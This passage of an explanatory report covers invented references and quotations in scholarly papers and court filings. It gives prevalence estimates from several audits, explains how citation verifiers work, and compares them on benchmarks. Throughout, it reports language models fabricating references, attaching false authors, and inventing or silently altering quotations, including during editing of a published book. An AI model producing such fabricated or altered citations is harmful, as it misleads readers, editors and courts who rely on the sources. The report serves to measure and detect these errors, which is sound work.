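The estimate could be too low, because the search compares only titles. It counts a real title with false authors as genuine, along with any fake that several papers have already cited. The estimate could also be too high. Databases have had years to add works cited in 2020 but only months to add the newest works cited in 2025, so more of the genuine references from 2025 may be unmatched. The Google Scholar search should catch many of these.

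Other evidence suggests that language models caused much of the rise. The rise was steepest from the middle of 2024, and excess rates were higher in the arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44). Papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This is more consistent with many authors accepting a few references from a model without checking them than with a few people producing papers full of fakes.

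### What the author lists reveal

Zhao and colleagues also compared the people named in invented references with those named in real ones. Because they could not tell which unmatched references were invented, they gave each one a probability. In the example above, every unmatched reference from that month would get a probability p of 0.44 of being invented and q of 0.56 of being unmatched for an ordinary reason. For matched references, both are zero. They then fitted the equation

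y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the feature of interest, such as the credited author's number of earlier publications. The terms γ and δ allow for the field and the date, α is a constant and ε is random variation. The main coefficient, β, estimates how far an invented reference differs from a real one.

On arXiv, the authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher's profile. Those who did match were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. Invented references also listed fewer authors. In many sciences the last author is the senior one, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in invented references.

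These differences are of little use for judging a single reference. Suppose 90% of authors in real references match a profile. About 70% of authors in invented references would then match one, so a missing profile would be three times as common in invented references as in real ones. At the arXiv rate of 0.39%, a missing profile would raise the chance that a reference is invented to only 1.2%.

A missing author profile is more useful as a clue when a search has already failed to find the reference, because the reference is then more likely to be fake to begin with. However, people who write obscure genuine works are also more likely to lack a profile, so a missing profile would probably be less than three times as common among the fakes as among the genuine works. Prominent names are even weaker evidence, because Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in the same papers also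 favoured prominent authors.

Knowing who wrote the citing paper also does little to identify invented references. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last authors who had published 62% less before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of invented references. But even if beginners' papers contain invented references at several times the average rate, nearly all of their references are real.

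The rest of the reference list is a better guide. Sakai and colleagues searched for the references of 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences and checked the unmatched ones by hand. They found an invented reference in 5% of the papers with one unmatched reference, 14% of those with two, 41% with three and 61% with four. Title-matching errors can affect any paper, but they seldom occur several times in the same list. Yet two-thirds of the papers with a confirmed fake had only one or two unmatched references, so an editor who investigates only papers with three or more will miss most of the papers with fakes.

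### The *Lancet* audit

The letter *Fabricated citations*, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, counts references that its authors believe to be invented. They examined 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026, and checked only references that carried a PubMed ID. Their program looked up each ID and compared the article it belonged to with the one the paper described. When the two differed, a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out differences in formatting. The program then searched four databases for the reference. They classified the reference as an error if the work turned up under another ID, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

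An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) misprints the first figure as 4,406.) In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025, and in early 2026 (the data cover the first seven weeks) it reached one in 277.

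About 91% of these papers had only one or two fabricated references. One of the worst, on a technique for urinary surgery, had 18 among its 30 references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). All 18 suited the narrow topic and named real urologists. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, which is worrying because doctors often rely on them.

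To validate the program, three people judged 500 entries without knowing its verdicts. This gave a precision, or positive predictive value, of 91%. If the entries were representative of the final list, around 360 of the 4,046 references would be false alarms. The reviewers did not always agree, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. The letter interprets this as agreement in about seven of ten cases, but kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

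κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed about 86% of the time.

The check did not measure what share of invented references the program missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that the letter also lacked considerable detail about its methods.

### Audits of computer science conferences

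Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built a program called RefChecker and ran it on accepted papers from three AI conferences and one computer security conference. RefChecker searches several databases, then searches the web for any reference it has not found. They counted a reference as hallucinated if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years, wrong venues and small differences in names.

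Usually fewer than 1% of references failed. But conference papers have long reference lists, and in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security contained at least two likely hallucinated references. Some award-winning papers also had them.

Other audits found lower rates in similar papers. The company GPTZero, whose data Ansari used, scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers and confirmed invented references in 53, about 1%. Xu and colleagues report that 1.61% of papers at eight AI and security conferences in 2025 had an invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% in the previous five years. Sakai and colleagues found invented references in 2.6% of papers from the 2025 conferences they studied, up from 0.3% in 2024. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports invented references in 2.3% of papers at one 2026 computing education conference.

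### Why the estimates differ

The share of papers that contain an invented reference cannot be compared directly with the share of references that are invented. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' study have about 30 references each. If 0.39% of references were invented and scattered at random, 11% of papers would contain at least one. The figure would be lower if invented references were clustered, because some papers would contain several.

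The rate also depends on how a fabricated reference is defined. RefChecker counts a real article listed with the wrong authors as fabricated, while a title search would accept it. This may partly explain why RefChecker's figure for NeurIPS is so much higher than GPTZero's, even though RefChecker's includes only papers with two or more failures.

The two largest audits differ widely on biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated more invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone than Topaz and colleagues found in over three years. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, about one twenty-seventh as many.

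The restriction to references with a PubMed ID is probably the main reason. A nonexistent article has no ID of its own, so the audit skipped invented references unless they carried the ID of another article. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suspects that publishers' software often attaches these IDs by loose matching.

The audit excluded 28.5 million references without an ID, or about 115,000 per 10,000 papers. If 1.2% of these were invented, they would account for the whole gap. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and similar material, but nobody has checked what share is invented. Some of the gap could also come from errors in Zhao and colleagues' baseline.

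Finally, automatic flags are often wrong, so an audit that reports them unchecked will find far more fabrication than one that reports only confirmed cases. These are the results when researchers checked flags by hand:

| Audit | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 (29%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 (10%) |
| Naddaf and Quill | 100 most suspicious papers of about 4,000 | 65 (65%) |
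| İlter | 326 references | 13 (4%) |

The criteria differed, and 136 of Xu and colleagues' 739 were real works with wrong details. Their review took 16 people about a month. From the 65 confirmed papers, Naddaf and Quill estimated that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. The true number may well be higher, because they checked only the 100 most suspicious papers and several hundred others also carried some risk.

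İlter's first audit shows how wrong an unchecked audit can be. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be found. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the words that followed and pieces of tables looked like references. In November İlter repeated the audit with the papers' original source files, found a rate of 0.14%, and withdrew the earlier claim. None of the 939 references that the first audit had called phantoms was invented, and most of the references that were invented were in papers from which the first audit had extracted no references.

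The excess method partly protects against this kind of mistake. If a program garbles the same share of references every year, those errors are already in the baseline, so subtracting the baseline removes them.

### How many survive moderation and peer review

ArXiv's moderators do not systematically check references when they screen submissions, but they still reject many of the worst papers. By August 2025, the excess rate among rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. But far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past moderation.

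They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. About 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high if some of those references were genuine, since editors would have had no reason to remove them. It also covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it shows that editors and reviewers seldom correct the reference lists of those papers, but not how many other papers they rejected.

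Journals may reject many submissions with invented references before they reach print. Grounded AI, which supplied the software for Naddaf and Quill, finds about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who edits a political economy journal, told them she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references.

In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers admitted that they did not check references thoroughly. ACL (2026), a language-technology conference, rejected submissions when its reviewers noticed nonexistent references, but still found them in over 100 accepted papers during its final checks. Among journals in PubMed Central, the rate of nonexistent references was clearly lower in the top tenth by citation impact and higher in the bottom tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

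When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had not corrected or otherwise responded to over 98% of the papers with invented references. Google Scholar has begun to list some of the invented works, because it creates entries from the reference lists of published papers. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024, so an author who looks up an invented reference there may now find it.

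## Checking references against databases

Few reviewers look up every reference in a paper, so conferences and publishers have begun to run the first check with a verifier, a program that tests whether a reference is real and correctly described. When invented references are rare, even a good verifier flags more genuine references than invented ones.

### From a line of text to a verdict

A typical verifier works as follows:

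1. Find the reference list in a paper and cut it into separate references.
2. Split each reference into authors, title, venue (the journal or conference), year and any identifier.
3. Search one or more databases for the closest real works.
4. Score how similar each of these works is to the reference.
5. Accept the reference if the best score is high, flag it if the score is low, and pass anything in between to a person.

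Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a simple one. A small language model splits the reference into fields, and the program searches the database Semantic Scholar. It rates the similarity of each field from 0 to 100 and combines the ratings:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the program finds no authors or no venue in the reference, it uses the title's score for the missing field.

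Suppose a paper cites a genuine workshop paper that came out two months ago. These made-up ratings show how the same reference can fare, with an invented reference for comparison:

| Situation | Title | Authors | Venue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, correctly read and in the database | 100 | 100 | 80 | 97 |
| Genuine, but the program reads the authors' names as part of the title | 65 | – | 80 | 67 |
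| Genuine, but missing from the database, so the closest match is another paper | 50 | 0 | 20 | 33 |
| Genuine, but so recent that the database has only a preprint with an earlier title | 60 | 100 | 0 | 61 |
| Invented, with a real title and venue but false authors | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |

The genuine reference scores lower than the invented one in all three cases where something goes wrong, so no threshold can separate them. A perfect title match alone earns 60 points, so a real title with false authors can never fall in the lowest category.

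Neralla and colleagues tried the program on the 100 invented NeurIPS references that Ansari had sorted. It labelled 66 of them likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The partial ones had average ratings of 94 for title and 8 for author, so the program detected most of them by their false author names. The test included no genuine references, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

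In İlter's second, more careful audit, the program first looked up the DOI and compared the title registered under it with the title in the reference. If that failed, it tried the preprint number, and it searched by title only if both failed. It also recorded "not found" and "not checked" separately, because a database that is down or refuses requests returns nothing even for a famous paper.

This procedure confirmed 93% of the references automatically. A second search failed to find 138 of the others. Only seven of these were invented, 57 were blog posts, theses and similar material, and nearly all the rest were genuine works. Checking only the references that the first search failed to find would have missed most of the 13 invented ones, because eight had titles close enough to a real one to count as partial matches. İlter identified those eight by reading the entries.

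### The HALLMARK benchmark

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares verifiers on 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine. Nearly all the genuine ones are machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023. The researchers made most of the rest by altering real references, had language models write some, and took 108 from published papers.

The faulty references cover 14 types of error. Those that are easy to catch include authors named John Doe and Jane Smith, or a publication year of 2030. A real title with another paper's authors is harder, because the verifier has to compare two fields. The hardest include titles that are one word off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

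These are results for the 1,119 references in the largest part of the benchmark:

| Verifier | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unaided | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.1, unaided | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, unaided | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Two-stage cascade | 99.0% | 3.7% |

DOI lookup checks only whether the identifier works, so it misses any invented reference that has a working DOI or no DOI. More than half of the genuine references in the benchmark also have no DOI.

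The unaided models classified each reference from memory. They detected nearly all the easy errors, but GPT-5.1 detected only 45% of the swapped author lists and 58% of the slightly wrong titles. Their false positive rates also varied over time and with the prompt. Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, with the same prompt and settings. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21%.

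### Why database access raised false alarms

With database access, GPT-5.1 could run up to five queries per reference, and it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Its false positive rate, already high at 41% without access, rose to 48%. The effect is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate rose from 13% to 43% when it could call a program that searches databases.

Every database lacks many genuine papers, and different databases lack different ones. Suppose three databases each lack 35% of the genuine papers and their gaps are unrelated. Then

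chance that at least one lacks a given paper = 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%

chance that all three lack it = 0.35³ ≈ 4%

Kim and colleagues looked up reference titles in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging a reference when at least one database had no matching title caught 84% of the faulty references but also flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging a reference only when all three had no match reduced false positives to 5% of genuine references, but caught only 25% of the faulty ones, because many of those use a real title. A verifier therefore also has to compare the reference's other details with the record it finds.

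The first stage of the cascade is a program called bibtex-updater, which searches several databases and compares each reference's authors, venue, year and DOI with those of the best match. It accepts or flags the references it can and sends the rest to a language model, which can make further searches.

In the version with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first stage settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet. Sonnet classified 151 of these as faulty and two as genuine, and left 84 undecided, which the researchers counted as flagged. Flagging all 237 without using the language model would therefore have changed the result for only two references.

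Nearly all of the cascade's success therefore comes from bibtex-updater, which had an advantage on this benchmark. Kim and colleagues developed the two together, and the benchmark's categories partly mirror bibtex-updater's checks. They also included genuine references only if they found the titles in at least two databases, so a program that searches databases should be able to confirm most of them. For these reasons they treat the cascade's results as an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking.

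A test on biomedical papers supports that caution. On its own, bibtex-updater reached a verdict on only 29% of 152 genuine references from 2021 to 2023. The language model was much more useful here, letting the cascade reach a verdict on all of them. But the cascade wrongly flagged 19% of them, five times the rate on machine learning papers.

Verifiers did even worse on very recent papers. The benchmark includes 35 genuine preprints from February 2026, and 15 of 18 verifiers flagged all of them. When Kim and colleagues gave models biomedical references from 2026, 89% of the false alarms came with an objection to the date, for example that 2026 was in the future.

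The risk of a false alarm also depends on where the cited work appeared. On average, the 18 verifiers flagged 44% of the genuine references to papers at ICML, a machine learning conference, and 9% of those to papers at CVPR, a computer vision conference. All the CVPR references in the public part of the benchmark have a DOI, and none of the ICML ones do.

### CiteAudit and real-world references

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a larger benchmark of 9,442 references in two parts, one containing 2,500 fakes made by altering genuine references and the other containing 467 faulty references found in real manuscripts and databases. They also built a verifier that first looks for a match among references it has already confirmed, then searches the web, and uses slower scholarly searches only for cases still unresolved.

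| Verifier | Detection, artificial fakes | False positives, artificial set | Detection, real-world errors | False positives, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| CiteAudit's own verifier | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPTZero's checker caught the same share of fakes in the artificial and real-world sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the artificial fakes are realistic. That comparison leaves out the genuine references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the artificial set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. A false positive rate measured on clean references may therefore be a poor guide to how a verifier will do on a real manuscript.

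The general-purpose models did poorly partly because they did not reliably search the web, even when instructed to. CiteAudit's verifier did much better, but its developers also built the test. CiteAudit classifies a reference as fake if any important detail is wrong, so many of its "fakes" would count as misattributed in this report.

### What a flag is worth

The benchmarks have a far higher share of faulty references than a normal paper does. In CiteAudit's real-world set, 14% of the references are faulty, and CiteAudit's own verifier is right about 75% of the references it flags. If 1% were faulty and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, it would be right about only 16% of them.

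Now take 10,000 references, of which 100 are fabricated, and the rates from HALLMARK. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag 91 of the fabricated references and 1,525 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about 6% of its flags would be right. The cascade would flag 99 fabricated and 366 genuine references, so about 21% would be right. The same calculation for a single reference list gives:

| Verifier | Flags that are right, if 1% of references are fabricated | False alarms in a list of 50 genuine references |
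|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, unaided | 6% | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | 2% | 24 |
| Two-stage cascade | 21% | 2 |

If one of the 50 references were invented, the cascade would almost certainly flag it, along with about two genuine ones. Someone could check those three references in a few minutes. GPT-5.1 with its databases would flag about 24 references, including the invented one.

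An automatic rule that rejects any paper with a flagged reference would wrongly reject many papers. If the cascade's errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 85% of lists of 50 genuine references (1 − 0.963⁵⁰). False alarms probably cluster in papers that cite recent or poorly indexed work, which would lower this figure but concentrate the wrongful rejections among those papers.

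The prevalence may also be lower than 1%. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.39% for arXiv, and at that prevalence about 9% of the cascade's flags and 2% of Opus 4.7's would be correct. The cascade's false positive rate would have to fall from 3.7% to 1% for half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%.

A conference with 10,000 submissions of 50 references each would have 500,000 references to check. If 1% of them were fabricated, the cascade would produce about 23,000 flags, of which about 18,000 would be false alarms. Kim and colleagues advise against rejecting papers automatically. They recommend that each flag list the databases searched and the results, and that authors be able to clear a flag by supplying a working identifier.

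### Asking a model the same question repeatedly

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Ayush Agrawal and colleagues proposed a check that needs no database. According to Neralla and colleagues, it treats inconsistent author lists as a sign that a reference is invented. Someone asks a model in several separate conversations who wrote a given paper. A model that has learned who wrote the paper should keep giving the same names, but a model that invented the paper has to make up the authors each time, so its answers should vary.

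One simple way to measure agreement between two answers is

agreement = names in both answers / different names in the two answers together

Suppose a model is asked three times who wrote a paper, and it names Chen and Patel, then Chen and Müller, then Rossi and Kim. The first two answers share one of three distinct names, for an agreement of 0.33, and the other two pairs of answers share none. The average agreement is 0.11, compared with 1 for a paper whose authors the model always names correctly.

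This method is limited because it measures the model's recall. A model will also give inconsistent authors for a genuine paper that rarely appeared in its training data, so many references to rarely cited work would look invented. The method could also miss a fake reference that combines a famous title with the right authors and a false journal.

No newer study seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, but HALLMARK's results are relevant. Kim and colleagues gave models only the titles of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked who wrote them. Opus 4.7 accepted as genuine 84% of the papers whose authors it could not name, so a model's failure to recall a paper's authors is weak evidence that the paper is invented.

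They also measured agreement between different models. Counting a reference as faulty when at least seven of 12 models flagged it gave a detection rate of 78% and a false positive rate of 19%. Requiring 11 of the 12 lowered these to 50% and 5%. Eleven models would almost never flag the same genuine reference if their mistakes were unrelated, so the models evidently tend to make the same mistakes.

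The researchers had made similar mistakes themselves. An audit of the benchmark found 52 genuine papers that they had labelled as fabricated. When three models then judged these papers, the majority vote was right for only a third of them.

The need for such a method may also have shrunk. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), both models rarely invented references.

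### What conferences, archives and journals do with flags

ICLR received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 conference and checked their references with a program that searched several databases and the web. ICLR (2026) reports that the program had a significant false positive rate and gives the example of a foreign-language paper whose title the authors had translated into English.

The senior reviewers responsible for each paper checked the flags first, then the programme chairs checked them all again, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. The chairs rejected papers with confirmed fake references without a normal decision on their merits, though authors could appeal. These papers were among 779 that ICLR rejected for various rule violations.

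ACL ran its automatic check on the 2026 papers after they had been accepted and no longer had to be anonymous. Experts reviewed all the flagged references, and the chairs rejected papers with a confirmed nonexistent reference. The organisers later decided that these papers must go through normal resubmission, although reviewers had already approved them.

The right response is less clear for papers already presented at a conference. After GPTZero's audit of NeurIPS, computer scientists argued over whether to retract papers with invented references or let their authors correct them. In the statistics blog post *machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) also asks what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

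Preprint archives have fewer people per paper to investigate flags. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's submissions have doubled in two years and that it began limiting them in October 2026 because its moderators could not keep up. Limiting submissions reduces the number of papers to moderate, but their references still need to be checked.

A false alarm that nobody checks could do great harm, because some journals punish forged references harshly. According to ScienceNet, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced in October 2026 that it would reject or retract any paper with forged references and ban all its authors for three to five years, or permanently. In serious cases it will also inform their employers and funders.

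Editors can also alert researchers whose names appear in invented references. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson about a false citation to her work (Retraction Watch, *Above and beyond*, 2026).

### Does a real paper with wrong details count?

Conferences and journals disagree about what counts as a hallucinated reference. According to Kim and colleagues, under ICML's 2026 instructions a reference is hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. A wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors do not count. ICLR also included real works with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", while ACL referred to nonexistent works without defining the term further.

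*Science Technology and Engineering* defines forged references much more broadly, to include real works that do not support the claim, works the authors never read, and works they copied from someone else's reference list while pretending to have consulted them. Bibliographic databases cannot show whether an author has read a paper.

The narrow definition makes sense for accusations of misconduct, because people made mistakes with venues and author names long before language models existed. The broader one includes some references that a model has clearly garbled, such as the reference to the Self-Refine paper with an invented author list. But it also groups authors who cite a preprint as a conference paper with authors who cite a paper that does not exist.

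The choice also affects which verifier is best. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types cover references to real works that give a wrong venue, an incomplete author list or similar faults. Its second public test set has 312 genuine references and 519 faulty ones, of which 139 belong to these four types. The cascade flagged 138 of the 139, and bibtex-updater alone flagged 83.

If those flags count as successes, the cascade is clearly better. If they count as false accusations, false alarms rise from about 18 to 156 for the cascade and from about 25 to 108 for bibtex-updater. The cascade's Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines hits and false alarms, then falls from 0.94 to 0.67, just below bibtex-updater's 0.69. A verifier that reports "no such work found" separately from "work found, but details differ" would let each editor apply their own definition.

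## Invented quotations

Confirming that a cited book exists does not show that it contains the quoted words. In May 2026 the New York Times examined parts of *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book on how AI affects truth, and found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. The Miami Herald's reprint of the Times story, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several of the quotations.

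### Four kinds of false quotation

Some false quotations are words nobody said or wrote. Rosenbaum's book quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror that reflects our own morality, but Swisher told the Times that she "never said that".

Other quotations are real words attributed to the wrong source or person (misattribution). Rosenbaum quoted the professor Meredith Broussard accurately, but cited her book *Artificial Unintelligence* for something she had said in a radio interview, so a search of the book would not find the quotation. A quotation can also be attributed to the wrong speaker. The legal news site Above the Law describes a lawyer who quoted the phrase "make a mockery of the law" from the US Supreme Court's Bostock opinion. The opinion's own word was "absurdity", and the lawyer's AI tool had taken "mockery" from other cases that the opinion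 quoted.

A paraphrase in quotation marks may get a person's views right but not the words. In April 2026 the Times published one as a remark by Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. According to the correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, an AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation.

The last kind is a real quotation with a change that alters its meaning, such as a missing "not". The change can happen after someone has checked the quotation. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing the book. Writers who use AI for editing therefore need to check the final text.

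### Searching the source

If the source is available, a program can check a quotation in four steps:

1. Normalise both texts. Put everything in lower case, use one style of quotation mark and dash, rejoin words split at the end of a line, and remove the square brackets that mark an editor's changes.
2. Search the source for an exact match.
3. If there is none, find the passage that needs the fewest changes to become the quotation.
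4. Compare the number of changes with a threshold, and show a person the differences.

The number of changes is called the edit distance. One change replaces, adds or removes a single word. Let D(i, j) be the fewest changes needed to match the first i words of the quotation with a passage that ends at word j of the source. The program calculates

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

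where c is 0 if word i of the quotation and word j of the source are the same, and 1 if they differ. Setting D(0, j) to 0 lets the passage begin anywhere in the source, and setting D(i, 0) to i counts quotation words with nothing to match. For a quotation of n words, the smallest D(n, j) belongs to the best match. Dividing by the length gives a score:

similarity = 1 − changes / n

In the first example below, from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson altered a quotation in a real legal brief. The second is made up.

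| Source | Quotation | Changes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the parties' dispute over arbitrability specifically falls within those carve-outs | the parties' dispute over arbitrability specifically resides within those exclusions | 2 words replaced | 0.80 |
| the drug did not reduce deaths in patients under 65 | the drug did reduce deaths in patients under 65 | 1 word omitted | 0.89 |

The omission reverses the medical finding but scores higher than the altered legal sentence, which still means the same. No similarity threshold can therefore separate harmless changes from serious ones, but a threshold is useful for deciding whether the source contains a near match. With a threshold of 0.6, the program would show both examples to a person with the differences marked, and report anything that scores lower as not found. Short quotations need more care, because one changed word in three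 already lowers the score to 0.67. For scanned documents, it is better to count changed letters, so that one misread letter does not count as a wrong word.

If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the program should split it there, search for each piece, and check that the pieces appear close together and in the right order. It should also display the words left out. Otherwise "the drug did … reduce deaths" would pass when the source says "the drug did not reduce deaths", because both pieces match exactly.

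Even if a quotation exactly matches text in the cited source, the source may be quoting someone else. A search of the Bostock opinion would probably have found the "mockery" phrase, but only the surrounding text would have shown that it came from another case.

### Long and short matches

A long exact match is strong evidence that a quotation came from the source, because two people rarely write the same long sentence independently. Suppose someone invents a quotation, and each of its words has a one in ten chance of matching the source if the previous words match. In a source of N words, the expected number of accidental matches for a quotation of k words is roughly

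N × 0.1ᵏ

If each word of a quotation has a one in ten chance of matching the word at a given place in a text, a book of 100,000 words would contain on average about 100 accidental matches for a three-word quotation, one for five words, and 0.00001 for ten. The one in ten is an assumption, but the number of matches falls quickly with length for any reasonable value. One of the briefs that Liu and colleagues used quotes the phrase "raise an inference", which could easily appear in many judgments. Long stock phrases are an exception, because courts repeat some of them word for word.

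If the program has the complete and correct text of the source and finds no exact match for a quotation, the quotation is not verbatim, whatever its length. A failed match doesn't show who changed the words or why.

### How well language models find misquotes

Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models can find misquotes and other citation errors. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, plus 300 model-written statements of what a case decided. To create misquotes, they had a language model replace one or two words of a genuine quotation with near-synonyms. The benchmark has 167 of these misquotes, along with nonexistent cases, wrong page numbers and misdescribed rulings.

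GPT-5, which could search the web and a free database of court opinions, found 95.2% of the misquotes in the test portion. This figure is approximate because the test portion, 30% of the benchmark, probably contained only about 50 misquotes. Weaker models found around half of the misquotes and misdescribed rulings.

Across all types of error, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the faulty passages, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were faulty. The coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. In ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the benchmark, a smaller share of flags would be correct.

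An exact search of the right text would detect every one of these word swaps, but that text can be hard to get. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or lacked page numbers. Commercial databases have more complete records, but many people who represent themselves in court cannot afford them.

The models also found genuine mistakes in the original briefs, which were all written before ChatGPT was released. One brief misquoted the phrase "so abstract and sweeping" from a Supreme Court opinion as "so theoretical and broad". A misquote therefore does not prove that anyone used a language model.

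No published benchmark seems to measure how often current models misquote a document they have been given. Liu and colleagues asked eight ChatGPT models to write legal documents, but checked only whether the cited cases existed under the right names. A test for misquotation would be easy to build, since a program could ask a model for exact quotations from a known document and then search the text for each one.

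### When there is no source to search

The person quoted may have said the words in a conversation that nobody recorded. Comparing the quotation with the person's known style, usually by counting common words, requires far more text than a quotation provides. Suppose one person uses "but" once in every 100 words and another once in every 200. A 20-word sentence by the first person has an 18% chance of containing the word, compared with 10% for the second, so its presence or absence is very weak evidence of whose sentence it is. In 5,000 words, the first person would typically use it between 36 and 64 times and the second between 15 and 35 times, which is enough to tell them apart.

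Real style tests combine many such words, most of which will be missing from any given sentence, so a single sentence is too short to test. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately these tests identify invented quotations.

The person quoted may notice signs of invention that a word count would not detect. Rosenbaum's book attributes the phrase "emotional and social signals" to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett told the Times that she would never say this, because signals are not emotional or social until the brain gives them that meaning. But invented quotations can also fit a person's views. The philosopher Lee McIntyre told the Times that one quotation in the book began with his real words and continued with a phrase he did not recall using. He considered the ideas in all the quotations the Times had flagged compatible with his work, so comparing only the ideas would not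 have revealed a problem.

It is more practical to check whether the speaker exists, attended the event, and could have known about the subject at the time. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, listed five supposed EFF experts whom a website called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months. Techdirt reports that none of the five exists. A quotation that passes these checks may still be false, because a real person at a real event may have said something else.

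Someone who knows which model supplied the quotation can also query that model repeatedly, as with references, to check whether the words, speaker and occasion stay the same. Genuine but obscure quotations would again look invented, while a popular misquotation might come back the same every time because the training text contains many copies of it. There appears to be no published measurement of this method's accuracy on quotations.

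### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the best count of court decisions about material that AI invented. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026, 1,390 of them from that year.

Most of these cases involve nonexistent court decisions, but Charlotin labels false quotations separately. Of the 50 most recent decisions in an early May 2026 version of the database, 12 involved false quotations. In four of the 12, false quotations were the only fault recorded, and all four filings came from lawyers. If the same share held for the whole database, about 560 cases would involve false quotations, though 50 decisions are too few for a precise estimate. The database leaves out misquotes that no court noticed.

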